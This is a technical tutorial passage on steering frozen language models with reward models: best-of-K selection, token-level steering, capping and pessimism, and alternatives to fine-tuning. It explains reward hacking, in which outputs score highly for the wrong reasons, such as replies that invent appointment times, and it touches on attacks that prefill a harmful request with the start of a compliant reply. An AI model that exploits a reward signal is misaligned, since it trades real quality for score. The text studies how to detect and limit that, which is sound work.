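Sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one never lowers the top score, but the chosen reply may be no better. Reward models make errors, and choosing the highest score favours replies that were scored too high. Over-optimisation begins when further steering raises the score but lowers the actual quality of the replies.

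### How selection inflates the score

Suppose four drafts are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, but best-of-4 picks the draft with the highest error, so its score is too high by 1.03σ on average. With 16 drafts the excess is 1.77σ, and with 100 it is 2.51σ. If every draft is worth 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the draft picked from 100 scores about 0.75 on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

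Independent errors like these waste work but don't make the output worse. If the drafts' true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the top-scoring draft's lead over the average reflects better quality. With σ at 0.1, the top-scoring of 16 drafts then has a score 0.25 above average and a true quality 0.125 above average.

The output gets worse when the reward model's errors follow a pattern that the search can find. Suppose 2 per cent of the frozen model's drafts give a time for a visit that nobody has booked. The reward model scores these drafts 0.95, but their true score is 0.1. The other drafts have true scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them perfectly.

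| K | Chance of sending a false appointment | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.94 | 0.21 |

Quality peaks when K is 5 or 6. This reward model would pass most tests because it orders 96 per cent of random pairs correctly and a calibration check on 100 held-out drafts would include only about two false appointments.

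Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit on the reward model's error on the chosen responses. If its average squared error on the frozen model's responses is ε², then its average squared error on the chosen responses is at most K · ε², because best-of-K makes no response more than K times as likely. Its average error on them is therefore at most √(K · ε²). In the example, ε² is 0.0145, so the limit at K = 16 is 0.48, and the actual gap between score and quality is 0.23. They also construct cases in which the loss grows with √K, up to logarithmic factors, so no better general guarantee is possible for best-of-K.

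### When quality must peak

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where stronger steering raises the reward model's average score and the KL divergence but lowers the average true reward. They call the setting with the highest true reward the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that true reward has at most one turning point as steering gets stronger, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

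As K grows, the output of best-of-K consists increasingly of the highest-scoring responses. If those are worse than the responses a moderate K selects, quality must peak and eventually fall, as it does with the false appointments.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that the good responses are those that score between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent. Best-of-K returns a good response 20 per cent of the time at K = 1, 24 per cent at K = 2, 4 per cent at K = 10 and 63 per cent at K = 1,000, so there are two turning points. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-K if true quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. A builder should therefore test settings across the whole range that the available compute allows, instead of stopping at the first decline.

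In their more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million weights, on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels. The small models then chose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell. In others the small model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, so it was best not to steer at all.

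Over-optimised output can still be better than unsteered output. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* tested best-of-K on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with Llama 3.1 as the frozen model. As K rose from 2 to 48, the average reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. But in the paper's main results, best-of-64 was 52.5 per cent accurate, compared with 44.1 per cent for the frozen model alone.

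### A token-level example

Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, 2026) found a more serious decline when they steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS, which scores each candidate token with a reward model for complete responses. They generated replies to 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, always choosing the token with the highest adjusted logit. They then had GPT-4 compare 300 of these replies with the frozen model's replies.

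At a steering strength of 0.5, there was no sign of reward hacking. At the higher strengths tested (1, 1.5 and 2), the average reward continued to rise, but the share of replies that GPT-4 judged better than or equal to the unsteered model's fell below 40 per cent. That share includes ties, so GPT-4 preferred the unsteered reply in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then capped the reward for each token. With a cap of 5, a reward of 8 counted as 5. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward but gave better results with GPT-4 at the higher strengths. With a cap of 2, hacking did not occur at any strength they tested.

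### Three failures with different symptoms

The decline in the Qwen3 test is exploitation, in which the text scores highly for something other than doing the task, though it may still be fluent. Over-steering is a second failure, in which the output is pushed so far from what the frozen model would write that the language breaks down, as when reward-augmented decoding lost fluency at high β. A third failure occurs when the text is unlike the reward model's training data and the scores stop being informative.

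| Failure | Reward model's score | Independent judgement | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises | Falls | The same trick recurs in high-scoring replies |
| Over-steering | Stalls or falls | Falls | Repetition, higher perplexity, lower diversity |
| Unfamiliar text | Prefix scores don't predict the final score | Falls or doesn't improve | Failures cluster in certain kinds of input |

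Wang, Lin and colleagues report a result that looks like mild over-steering. On questions from Reddit, they rescaled the rewards used to train a prefix scorer to fill a fixed range. Steering with that scorer lowered measured diversity from 0.77 to 0.69, while the average reward stayed at about 3.1.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also report a probable case of the third failure. They trained a prefix scorer on ten responses from Llama 3 to each of 10,000 prompts, and even weak steering with it lowered the reward of the finished replies. With a second reward model, the gain was at most 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help. ARGS improved the same frozen model's replies, so the reward model itself was usable. They suggest that the prefix scorer had not generalised from the training prompts to the test prompts.

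These failures need different remedies. Lowering β helps with the first two, but a scorer that is uninformative about a class of prompts needs training examples of that class. The failures can also occur together, since strong steering produces text unlike the scorer's training data.

### Harm inherited from the labels

Overall averages miss some errors that come from the labels, because the usual tests share the labels' faults. Toxicity is the best-studied example. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods of reducing toxicity to a medium-sized GPT-2. All four used the Jigsaw comments, which Deng and Raffel later used for reward-augmented decoding. One method was best-of-10 with a toxicity classifier, two steered the model during generation, and one retrained it.

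Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured how well the steered models predicted harmless tweets. With PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's hidden states, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also tested GeDi, which uses a second language model to adjust the model's output probabilities, at different steering strengths. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent White-aligned English, and under strong steering it was almost 400 times as high.

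Crowdworkers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. The steered text was less toxic, but its quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English, and it tended to change the subject.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to two faults in the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A classifier can then lower its training error by treating the words themselves as toxic.

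Strong steering magnifies even a small bias. If a reward model scores a harmless word 0.02 too low because it names a group, a β of 10 divides the word's odds by 1.2. A β of 100 divides them by 7.4, and a β of 300 by about 400. Deng and Raffel's toxicity tests used β values from 10 to 300.

Automatic tests can miss the harm an intervention causes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that simple interventions improved automatic toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts but made models worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong interventions, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer's remaining high toxicity ratings.

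The problem persists in newer models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on the African American Language texts and frequently gave them lower scores. They also steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that toxicity classifiers still often learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. It adds that a single cut-off treats groups unequally if the same score corresponds to a different accuracy for each group, so passing uncertain cases to a person doesn't automatically solve the problem.

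Weaker steering reduces this harm, but it also reduces the intended effect. The builder can test for the harm by writing pairs of replies that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and comparing the reward model's scores. Correcting a difference requires better labels, for instance from annotators who know the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues warned that methods for reducing the effect of biased labels during training were far from perfect.

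### Choosing K or β from graded samples

The simplest remedy for exploitation is to stop before the peak. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates where the peak is from responses that have both a reward model score and a true grade. The grades can come from people or a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request.

For best-of-K, the builder can estimate the average quality at any K by multiplying each response's grade by the selection factor derived earlier, K · v^(K−1), and averaging the results. Here v is the share of responses with a lower score than that response. HedgeTune finds the K at which this estimate stops rising.

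The method also works for soft best-of-K, which samples K responses and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). A large K then doesn't force the system to take the top score, because β separately limits how strongly selection favours high scores. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, sets K to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for its average reward.

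In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model inaccurate only for its top 5 per cent of responses. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-K with a tuned β achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-K.

HedgeTune needs grades for the responses that strong selection would choose, but a random sample contains few such responses. With 200 graded responses, the weighted grades carry about as much information as 24 equally weighted grades at K = 16, and about as much as four at K = 100. HedgeTune also gives one setting for all prompts, although the best setting may vary between prompts.

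### Limiting the effect of high scores

Capping the reward limits how much any one score can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and B, steering can make a response at most exp(β · B) times as likely as under the frozen model, so the KL divergence is at most β · B. With B and β both at 2, the divergence is at most 4. In token-level steering, this limit applies to each token, and the divergences add up over a reply.

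But a cap also gives good and excellent responses the same reward. On the Reddit questions, capping the rewards behind a prefix scorer reduced the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the frozen model's 2.95. With ARGS, capping made almost no difference. These averages come from the same reward model that did the steering, so they can't show whether the responses got worse.

Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that when rewards are capped at B, the best reward function gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to the rest, with a different threshold for each prompt. Their practical version replaces this step function with a smooth curve. GPT-4 judged the resulting replies better than or equal to those from the original rewards in 67 per cent of comparisons on average, which overstates the advantage because it includes ties.

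Huang and colleagues limit high scores differently. Their method, inference-time pessimism, multiplies a response's probability by

max(0, (r − λ) / c)

where r is the score, c is a penalty chosen by the builder, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows in proportion to the score, whereas the tilted distribution's factor grows exponentially. In the earlier example of three replies about a leak, with scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, setting c to 0.3 gives a λ of 0.12 and factors of 0.27, 1.93 and 2.6. The replies' probabilities change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 16, 58 and 26.

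To apply this, the system samples many responses and estimates λ from their scores. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, and stops when it accepts one. For a fixed c, Huang and colleagues prove a minimum level of performance that holds however many samples the system draws. Best-of-K has no such guarantee, because K controls both how many responses the system searches and how heavily it relies on the scores.

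The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, relative to the frozen model, Phi-3-Mini. The uncertainties are about one point.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion weights | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

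Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best c for each case but kept K at 8,192. They also point out that best-of-K should be close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. A builder who tunes K may therefore gain little from the more complicated pessimistic method.

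### Trusting the frozen model more, or asking several scorers

A response that the frozen model considers very unlikely deserves some suspicion, even if its score is high. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, build this into the tilted distribution by raising the frozen model's probability to a power α:

p(y|x)^α · exp(β · r(x, y)), rescaled to add up to one

With α at 2, a response four times as probable as another starts with sixteen times the weight. If the candidates are already samples from the frozen model, the system only has to add (α − 1) · log p to β times each score. SLOP ("sharpened logarithmic opinion pool") extends the sum to several reward models or language models, each with its own weight. An algorithm sets the weights to maximise the average true reward on a small calibration set.

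One test combined a model that reads images with an artificial reward model of adjustable accuracy to answer multiple-choice science questions. It used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The combination generally did better than either model alone. When the reward model was less accurate than guessing, the calibration gave it a negative weight, so a high reward score counted against an answer.

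In the second test, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The probabilities that all four models assigned to each solution served as its scores. Calibration again used 200 problems.

| Model writing the solutions | Alone | Strongest best-of-K | SLOP, highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
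| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The gains over best-of-K are modest and disappear when the strongest model writes the solutions. The maths test also used no trained reward model, so it provides only indirect evidence about exploiting one.

Adding scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the Gaussian model that Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyse, four scorers that are each right 84 per cent of the time are together right 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are right 90 per cent of the time, and adding more such scorers cannot raise this above 92 per cent. Reward models trained on the same supervisors' marks would all miss the errors those supervisors miss.

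### Steering only where the model is uncertain

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* reduces the opportunities for exploitation by leaving most tokens alone. Its method, GGRO, computes the entropy of the frozen model's next-token distribution, which is the average of −log p over the possible tokens. An entropy of 1.5 corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO does the following:

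1. It uses the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if one token replaced another, to choose a token to insert.
2. The frozen model continues from that token until it is uncertain again.
3. GGRO repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose steadily as GGRO's attempts per segment increased to eight, while the average reward levelled off. GGRO finally reached 54.0 per cent accuracy, against 52.5 for best-of-64. Its advantage over best-of-64 was larger on harmful requests where an attacker had already written the start of a compliant reply. The frozen model complied with 54 per cent of these requests, best-of-64 with 34 and GGRO with 26. With a smaller frozen model and a weaker reward model, GGRO only matched best-of-64 on helpfulness.

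The results depend on the threshold. On 100 harmful requests, a threshold of 1.5 led to insertions at about 10 per cent of tokens and compliance with 26 per cent of requests. Raising the threshold to 2 cut insertions to 6 per cent of tokens but raised compliance to 38 per cent. GGRO took less than a third as long as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, but about a quarter longer on short conversational replies. It needs the reward model's gradients, which a service that returns only scores does not provide. GGRO also never intervenes when the model is confident but wrong.

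### Setting the steering strength

Each of these methods requires the builder to choose at least one number, and the reward model's score can't guide that choice. The following procedure instead uses grades that the reward model never trained on.

1. **Choose an independent measure.** Grades from people or checks by a program are best. A language model judge is cheaper, but the builder should first compare it with some human grades. A second reward model is a weak substitute. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that two public reward models disagreed on 40 per cent of pairs of responses, and chose the same best response out of ten for only 20 per cent of prompts.
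2. **Set aside two groups of new prompts,** one for choosing the setting and one for confirming it. Both should include the dialects, groups and unusual requests that the system will meet.
3. **Generate replies at several strengths.** For β, start at 0 and roughly double each time. For K, sample 32 replies per prompt once and find the winner among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each doubling leaves the winner unchanged half the time, so 100 prompts need about 350 grades instead of 600.
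4. **Grade the replies without knowing which setting produced them.** Record the reward, length, repetition and perplexity beside each grade, and compute the averages for each kind of prompt as well as overall.
5. **Read the replies with high scores and low grades.** These are where a pattern such as the false appointments becomes visible, and they make useful new training examples.
6. **Take the weakest setting whose average grade is close to the best.** If the differences between two settings' grades have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 0.03, so a lead of 0.02 means little. If no setting clearly beats the frozen model, leave steering off.
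7. **Confirm the choice on the second group of prompts.** Picking the best of six noisy averages brings back the winner's curse, so the winning average is probably too high. Repeat the procedure whenever the frozen model, the reward model or the kind of request changes.

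## Choosing between a reward model, fine-tuning and other ways to adapt a fixed model

If steering fails its tests or makes each reply too expensive, the builder can often use the same labels in another way. The options depend on the builder's access to the model. A builder who has the weights can retrain the model and read its logits, while one who rents the model may get the logits or only the finished text.

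### When the builder has the weights

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on examples of the task. The standard loss for each token in an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This teaches the model to imitate the examples, so the housing association would train it only on replies with high marks. To use the low marks too, the association would need reinforcement learning with a reward model, or a method that trains on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation.

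Fine-tuning takes more computation than best-of-4 at the start and less per reply. Suppose that 2,000 of the association's replies are good enough to imitate and that training goes through them twice. Each pass has to read the text and, on top of that, compute the weight updates, which takes about twice as much computation as the reading. Training therefore takes about as much computation as reading 12,000 replies. Best-of-4 writes three extra replies per complaint, so by this count fine-tuning uses less total computation after about 4,000 complaints. It saves running time sooner, because a model can read a whole training example at once but has to write one token at a time. The count leaves out the extra memory that training needs, which LoRA reduces.

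Steering and fine-tuning seldom differ enough in quality to decide the choice between them. GenARM performed about as well as direct preference optimisation, and reward-augmented decoding came close to two retraining methods on GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning suits a stable task with many requests, while steering is more suitable when requirements change often.

The two can also work together, because a fine-tuned model defines a reward. If the original model gives a token the probability p and the fine-tuned model gives it p′, the reward is log(p′/p). Steering the original model with this reward at β = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, since p · exp(log(p′/p)) = p′.

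Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, use this ratio to go further than the fine-tuning did. Their method, SVDecode, fine-tunes a model briefly, usually for one pass over the data. It then changes the fine-tuned model's logit for each token t by

μ · p′(t) · (log(p′(t)/p(t)) − KL(p′ ‖ p))

where μ is the strength. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but μ comes from labelled examples and can be negative, which corrects it.) Suppose fine-tuning has raised "Tuesday" from 10 to 30 per cent, lowered "soon" from 60 to 40 and left "later" at 30. With μ at 2, SVDecode raises "Tuesday" to 50 per cent.

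SVDecode also rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Without this rule, the share of truthful answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights fell from 55.5 to 0.02 per cent, and the output broke down into repeated characters.

On eight sets of commonsense questions, SVDecode raised the same model's average accuracy from 75.5 per cent with LoRA alone to 77.1. For a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, accuracy rose from 85.5 to 86.1 per cent. The LoRA models had trained for only one pass, but in a separate test SVDecode still helped after five. SVDecode requires running both the original and the fine-tuned model for every token. Hu and colleagues also prove that a small SVDecode step is equivalent to a step of fine-tuning, but the proof would work for a change to the logits in any direction, so it doesn't explain why this direction helps.

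### When the builder can read the logits

Most of the token-level methods described earlier need only the frozen model's logits. If the labelled data consists of good examples rather than scores, the builder can train the second model with the same loss used in fine-tuning.

One reason to do so is that models get replaced. A builder who has fine-tuned an old model can carry the result over to a new one by adding log(p′/p) from the old model to the new model's logits. This is called emulated fine-tuning, and it means running three models for every token. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, reduce that to two by training a reward model to supply the ratio directly:

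1. The frozen model and the reward model both read the example up to some point.
2. The reward model outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the system adds these to the frozen model's log-probabilities.
3. The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the reward model, and only the reward model, to make the example's next token more probable.

For an example whose next token is t, the loss is

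−log p(t) − r(t) + log E[exp(r)]

where E is the average over the frozen model's next-token distribution. Training therefore raises the reward for the token in the example and lowers it for the tokens that the frozen model would write instead. The steering strength stays at 1 because the reward model learns the right scale by itself.

In one example, a reward model trained with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a question about how many more candies one boy had than another. The larger model answered "18" on its own, but with steering it wrote out its working and reached the correct answer, 21. The reward model had apparently learned to favor step-by-step working.

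Chijiwa and colleagues trained their reward models on Tulu v2, a large set of instructions with responses. Steering with these models gave accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning on school maths and following instructions. A 7-billion-weight reward model raised the time per token of a 13-billion-weight model from 26.0 to 27.8 milliseconds, while emulated fine-tuning raised it to 39.8. The advantage was smaller for the 8-billion-weight model, which took 17.1 milliseconds per token alone, 22.7 with a 1-billion-weight reward model and 24.4 with emulated fine-tuning.

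Training a reward model takes at least as much compute as fine-tuning. In tests with image models, each training step took 21 to 30 per cent longer because the frozen model has to run as well. The method saves compute only when the builder reuses the reward model with another frozen model.

*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same calculation by treating the frozen model's predictions as noisy labels that a second language model has to correct. Its method, Plugin, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the frozen model gives "soon", "on" and "at" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second model gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the results are about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The second model's log-probabilities act as rewards, as in GenARM, but Plugin uses the same loss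 as Chijiwa and colleagues. The practical difference is that Plugin's second model can be small, with just one layer.

The table gives BLEU scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on four writing tasks. Hiranandani and colleagues set aside 40 per cent of the labelled examples to choose settings.

| Task | Labelled examples | Frozen model | Three examples in the prompt | Plugin | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
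| Restaurant descriptions | 4,299 | 32.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Sentences from given facts | 844 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Sentences from given words | 2,026 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 745 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

LoRA scores higher than Plugin on every task, but never by much more than one point. Plugin therefore achieves most of the improvement that fine-tuning does, with fewer labels than the housing association has. It also clearly beats prompting with examples, the obvious method to try first. Three people compared 100 Adidas descriptions with the originals, and judged Plugin's closer than those from three-example prompting about 81 per cent of the time. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, Plugin needed about 4 per cent more computation than LoRA to write a text.

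With so few labels, a second model with more layers overfitted, but one that started from the pre-trained GPT-2 Small gave better results. Hiranandani and colleagues warn that changing token probabilities may not be enough for tasks that require complex reasoning. They also had to use open models in place of closed ones, and their paper is partly an appeal to companies to release logits.

Both methods learn by imitation, so they share fine-tuning's drawback when labels are graded. They can either use a reply marked 2 out of 5 as an example to imitate or leave it out.

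### Skipping the training

Training a separate model for each person whose style a system should copy is expensive. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, instead estimate how fine-tuning on an author's past writing would have changed the logits, and add that change directly:

1. The frozen model reads the author's past writing. At each position, the system subtracts the predicted probabilities from the correct answer, which is 1 for the word the author used and 0 for the rest. If the author wrote "Tuesday" where the model gave it 20 per cent, the difference for "Tuesday" is 0.8.
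2. The model reads the past writing and the current prompt ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In each run, the same parts are off for both texts.
3. The system looks at how the logits for the two texts vary together across the ten runs. From this it estimates how a correction to one would carry over to the other.
4. It applies that estimate to the differences from step 1 and adds the result to the prompt's logits.

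The correction builds up over several hundred small steps, and the differences are recalculated each time. Step 3 works because both texts pass through the same weights, so a disturbance that affects one tends to affect the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on paper titles, news headlines and reworded tweets. With Qwen3 8B, its average ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap with what the author wrote, was 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.271 for five examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.287, 0.259 and 0.198. Fine-tuning was better on paper titles with Qwen3. Annotators preferred the method's imitation of the author's style in 31 of 50 comparisons with fine-tuning, a margin that could be due to chance.

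Based on a count of operations, the method needs an estimated less than 7 per cent of the computation of comparable fine-tuning. That count covers adapting to an author, not long use. The estimate in step 3 depends on the current text, so every new reply needs its own dropout runs, whereas a fine-tuned model answers at normal speed. The method is most promising for a service with many authors who each make few requests. In theory it needs only logits, but a commercial service is unlikely to let customers switch on dropout, so in practice the builder has to run the model.

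### When the builder gets only text

A builder who can access only the model's text can put examples in the prompt or choose among several responses. Best-of-K with a reward model trained on scores is the natural choice for the housing association because it uses every mark.

BBox-Adapter, which Sun, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, suits a builder who has only good answers. It trains a small scorer to pick out the reference answer from a set that also contains the frozen model's own samples. For a reference answer y₀ and samples y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

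−log( exp(r(x, y₀)) / (exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(r(x, yₙ))) )

If the reference scores 2 and three samples score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. With one sample, this is the Bradley-Terry loss, and it also leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined. Given enough data, the score approaches the logarithm of the ratio between the reference writer's probability of producing a response and the frozen model's. Steering with that score at β = 1 would make the frozen model write like the references. BBox-Adapter also penalises very large scores to keep training stable.

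Treating every sample as bad risks teaching the scorer to recognise who wrote a text. BBox-Adapter reduces this risk by training in rounds. After the first round, the bad examples come from the steered system, so the scorer is trained to correct the faults that remain. Another AI model can also pick out good samples to add to the references.

The system writes a response one sentence at a time, using beam search with the scorer. This requires a service that will continue a text it is given.

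The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and a scorer with at most 0.3 billion weights. The last column gives the results of fine-tuning through Microsoft's Azure service, which trains the model for customers without giving them its weights.

| Questions | Frozen model | BBox-Adapter | Fine-tuned by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no, several steps) | 66.6% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
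| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.5% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.0% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 72.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

BBox-Adapter gained 5.7 to 6.8 points on every task, while fine-tuning gained 2.4 to 18. BBox-Adapter cost about 31 times less to train than fine-tuning and 1.8 times less to run, although those ratios depend on Microsoft's prices at the time. If a provider offers fine-tuning, it is worth trying on part of the data, unless the builder can't share the labelled examples with the provider.

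### Moving a reward model to another frozen model

A builder who switches to a different frozen model may be able to keep the same reward model. Mudgal and colleagues applied their prefix scorer, without retraining it, to other PaLM 2 models that it had not been trained with, and steering still improved the replies.

Deng and Raffel used their GPT-2 reward model to steer Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion weights. For the largest, steering at β = 100 lowered the average worst toxicity by 31 per cent, from 0.337 to 0.232, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-2 Large at the same strength. They suspect the effect was weaker because LLaMA and the reward model use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

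A reward model that scores partial responses can misjudge them if it splits words into tokens differently from the frozen model. Suppose the frozen model writes "plumber" as "plum" and "ber", while the reward model has a single token for the whole word. After the first piece, the reward model has to score a sentence that appears to be about a plum. A reward model that outputs one number per vocabulary token has a worse problem, because its numbers don't correspond to the frozen model's tokens. Chijiwa and colleagues therefore require both models to have the same vocabulary. Reward models that score only complete responses avoid the difficulty.

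A reward model may not transfer well to another frozen model even if the two share a vocabulary. A prefix value trained on one model's completions may be wrong for a model that finishes the same sentence differently. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that the steered output stays similar if the old and new frozen models give similar probabilities, but builders usually change models to get different behaviour. The BBox-Adapter scorer trained with GPT-3.5 raised the average accuracy of two other models by 6.9 and 4.5 points, but it hardly changed their results on school maths. A transferred reward model therefore needs to be tested with the new model, and the steering strength will probably need to change.

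### Steering a model that somebody has already tuned

The frozen model can be one that has already been tuned. Mudgal and colleagues applied block selection to a model tuned with direct preference optimisation and got good results with fewer candidates per block. Tuning can reduce the number of candidates needed by making good responses more common. If it raises their frequency from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the chance of finding at least one among eight samples rises from 0.8 to 15 per cent.

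Steering can also correct a bias from earlier fine-tuning. Hiranandani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on facts about infrastructure and then tested it on facts about people. Only 18 per cent of the sentences it wrote were about people. Adding Plugin, trained on a small set of facts about people, raised the share to 71 per cent.

Better prompts also help. With GPT-2 XL on the restaurant task, an automatically optimised prompt scored 22.9 BLEU and Plugin with an ordinary prompt scored 24.7, while the two together scored 45.3. A builder should therefore improve the prompt first, then train the reward model on responses to the improved prompt.

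### What freezing preserves

Freezing the weights prevents permanent damage to the model's other abilities, because turning off the reward model restores the original model exactly. Zhang and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method, though they didn't test it on other tasks.

Frozen weights don't protect those abilities while steering is on. Chijiwa and colleagues found that their reward model lowered the programming scores of Falcon3 models with 7 and 10 billion weights. They think the small model used in training had improved so little at programming that the reward model learned nothing useful about programming and only added noise. If the association's model also answers questions about rent, the builder should test those answers with steering on, or apply the reward model only to complaints.

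Freezing a model also preserves its bad behaviour, so the toxic text that steering prevented will return if the reward model fails or someone uses the frozen model without it. A system that relies on steering for safety should therefore stop when the reward model is unavailable rather than send unsteered text. Steering is no safeguard if other people will receive the model's weights, because they can leave out the reward model.

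### Which method to try first

The table assumes that the builder has already tried a better prompt.

| Situation | First choice | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available, one stable task, many requests | LoRA fine-tuning | May harm other abilities |
| Weights or logits, graded labels, strength must be adjustable | Best-of-K, then token-level steering | Token-level steering needs a reliable prefix scorer |
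| Logits, a few thousand good examples, no grades | Plugin | Weak evidence for complex reasoning |
| Logits, frozen model changes often within one family | Portable Reward Tuning | Needs the same vocabulary |
| Many authors with few requests each, model run in-house | Weightless Fine-Tuning | Extra runs for every reply |
| Text only, graded labels | Best-of-K | Cost grows with K |
| Text only, good answers but no grades | BBox-Adapter, or the provider's fine-tuning | Scorer may learn who wrote the text |
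| Other people will receive the weights | Fine-tuning | Steering is easy to remove |
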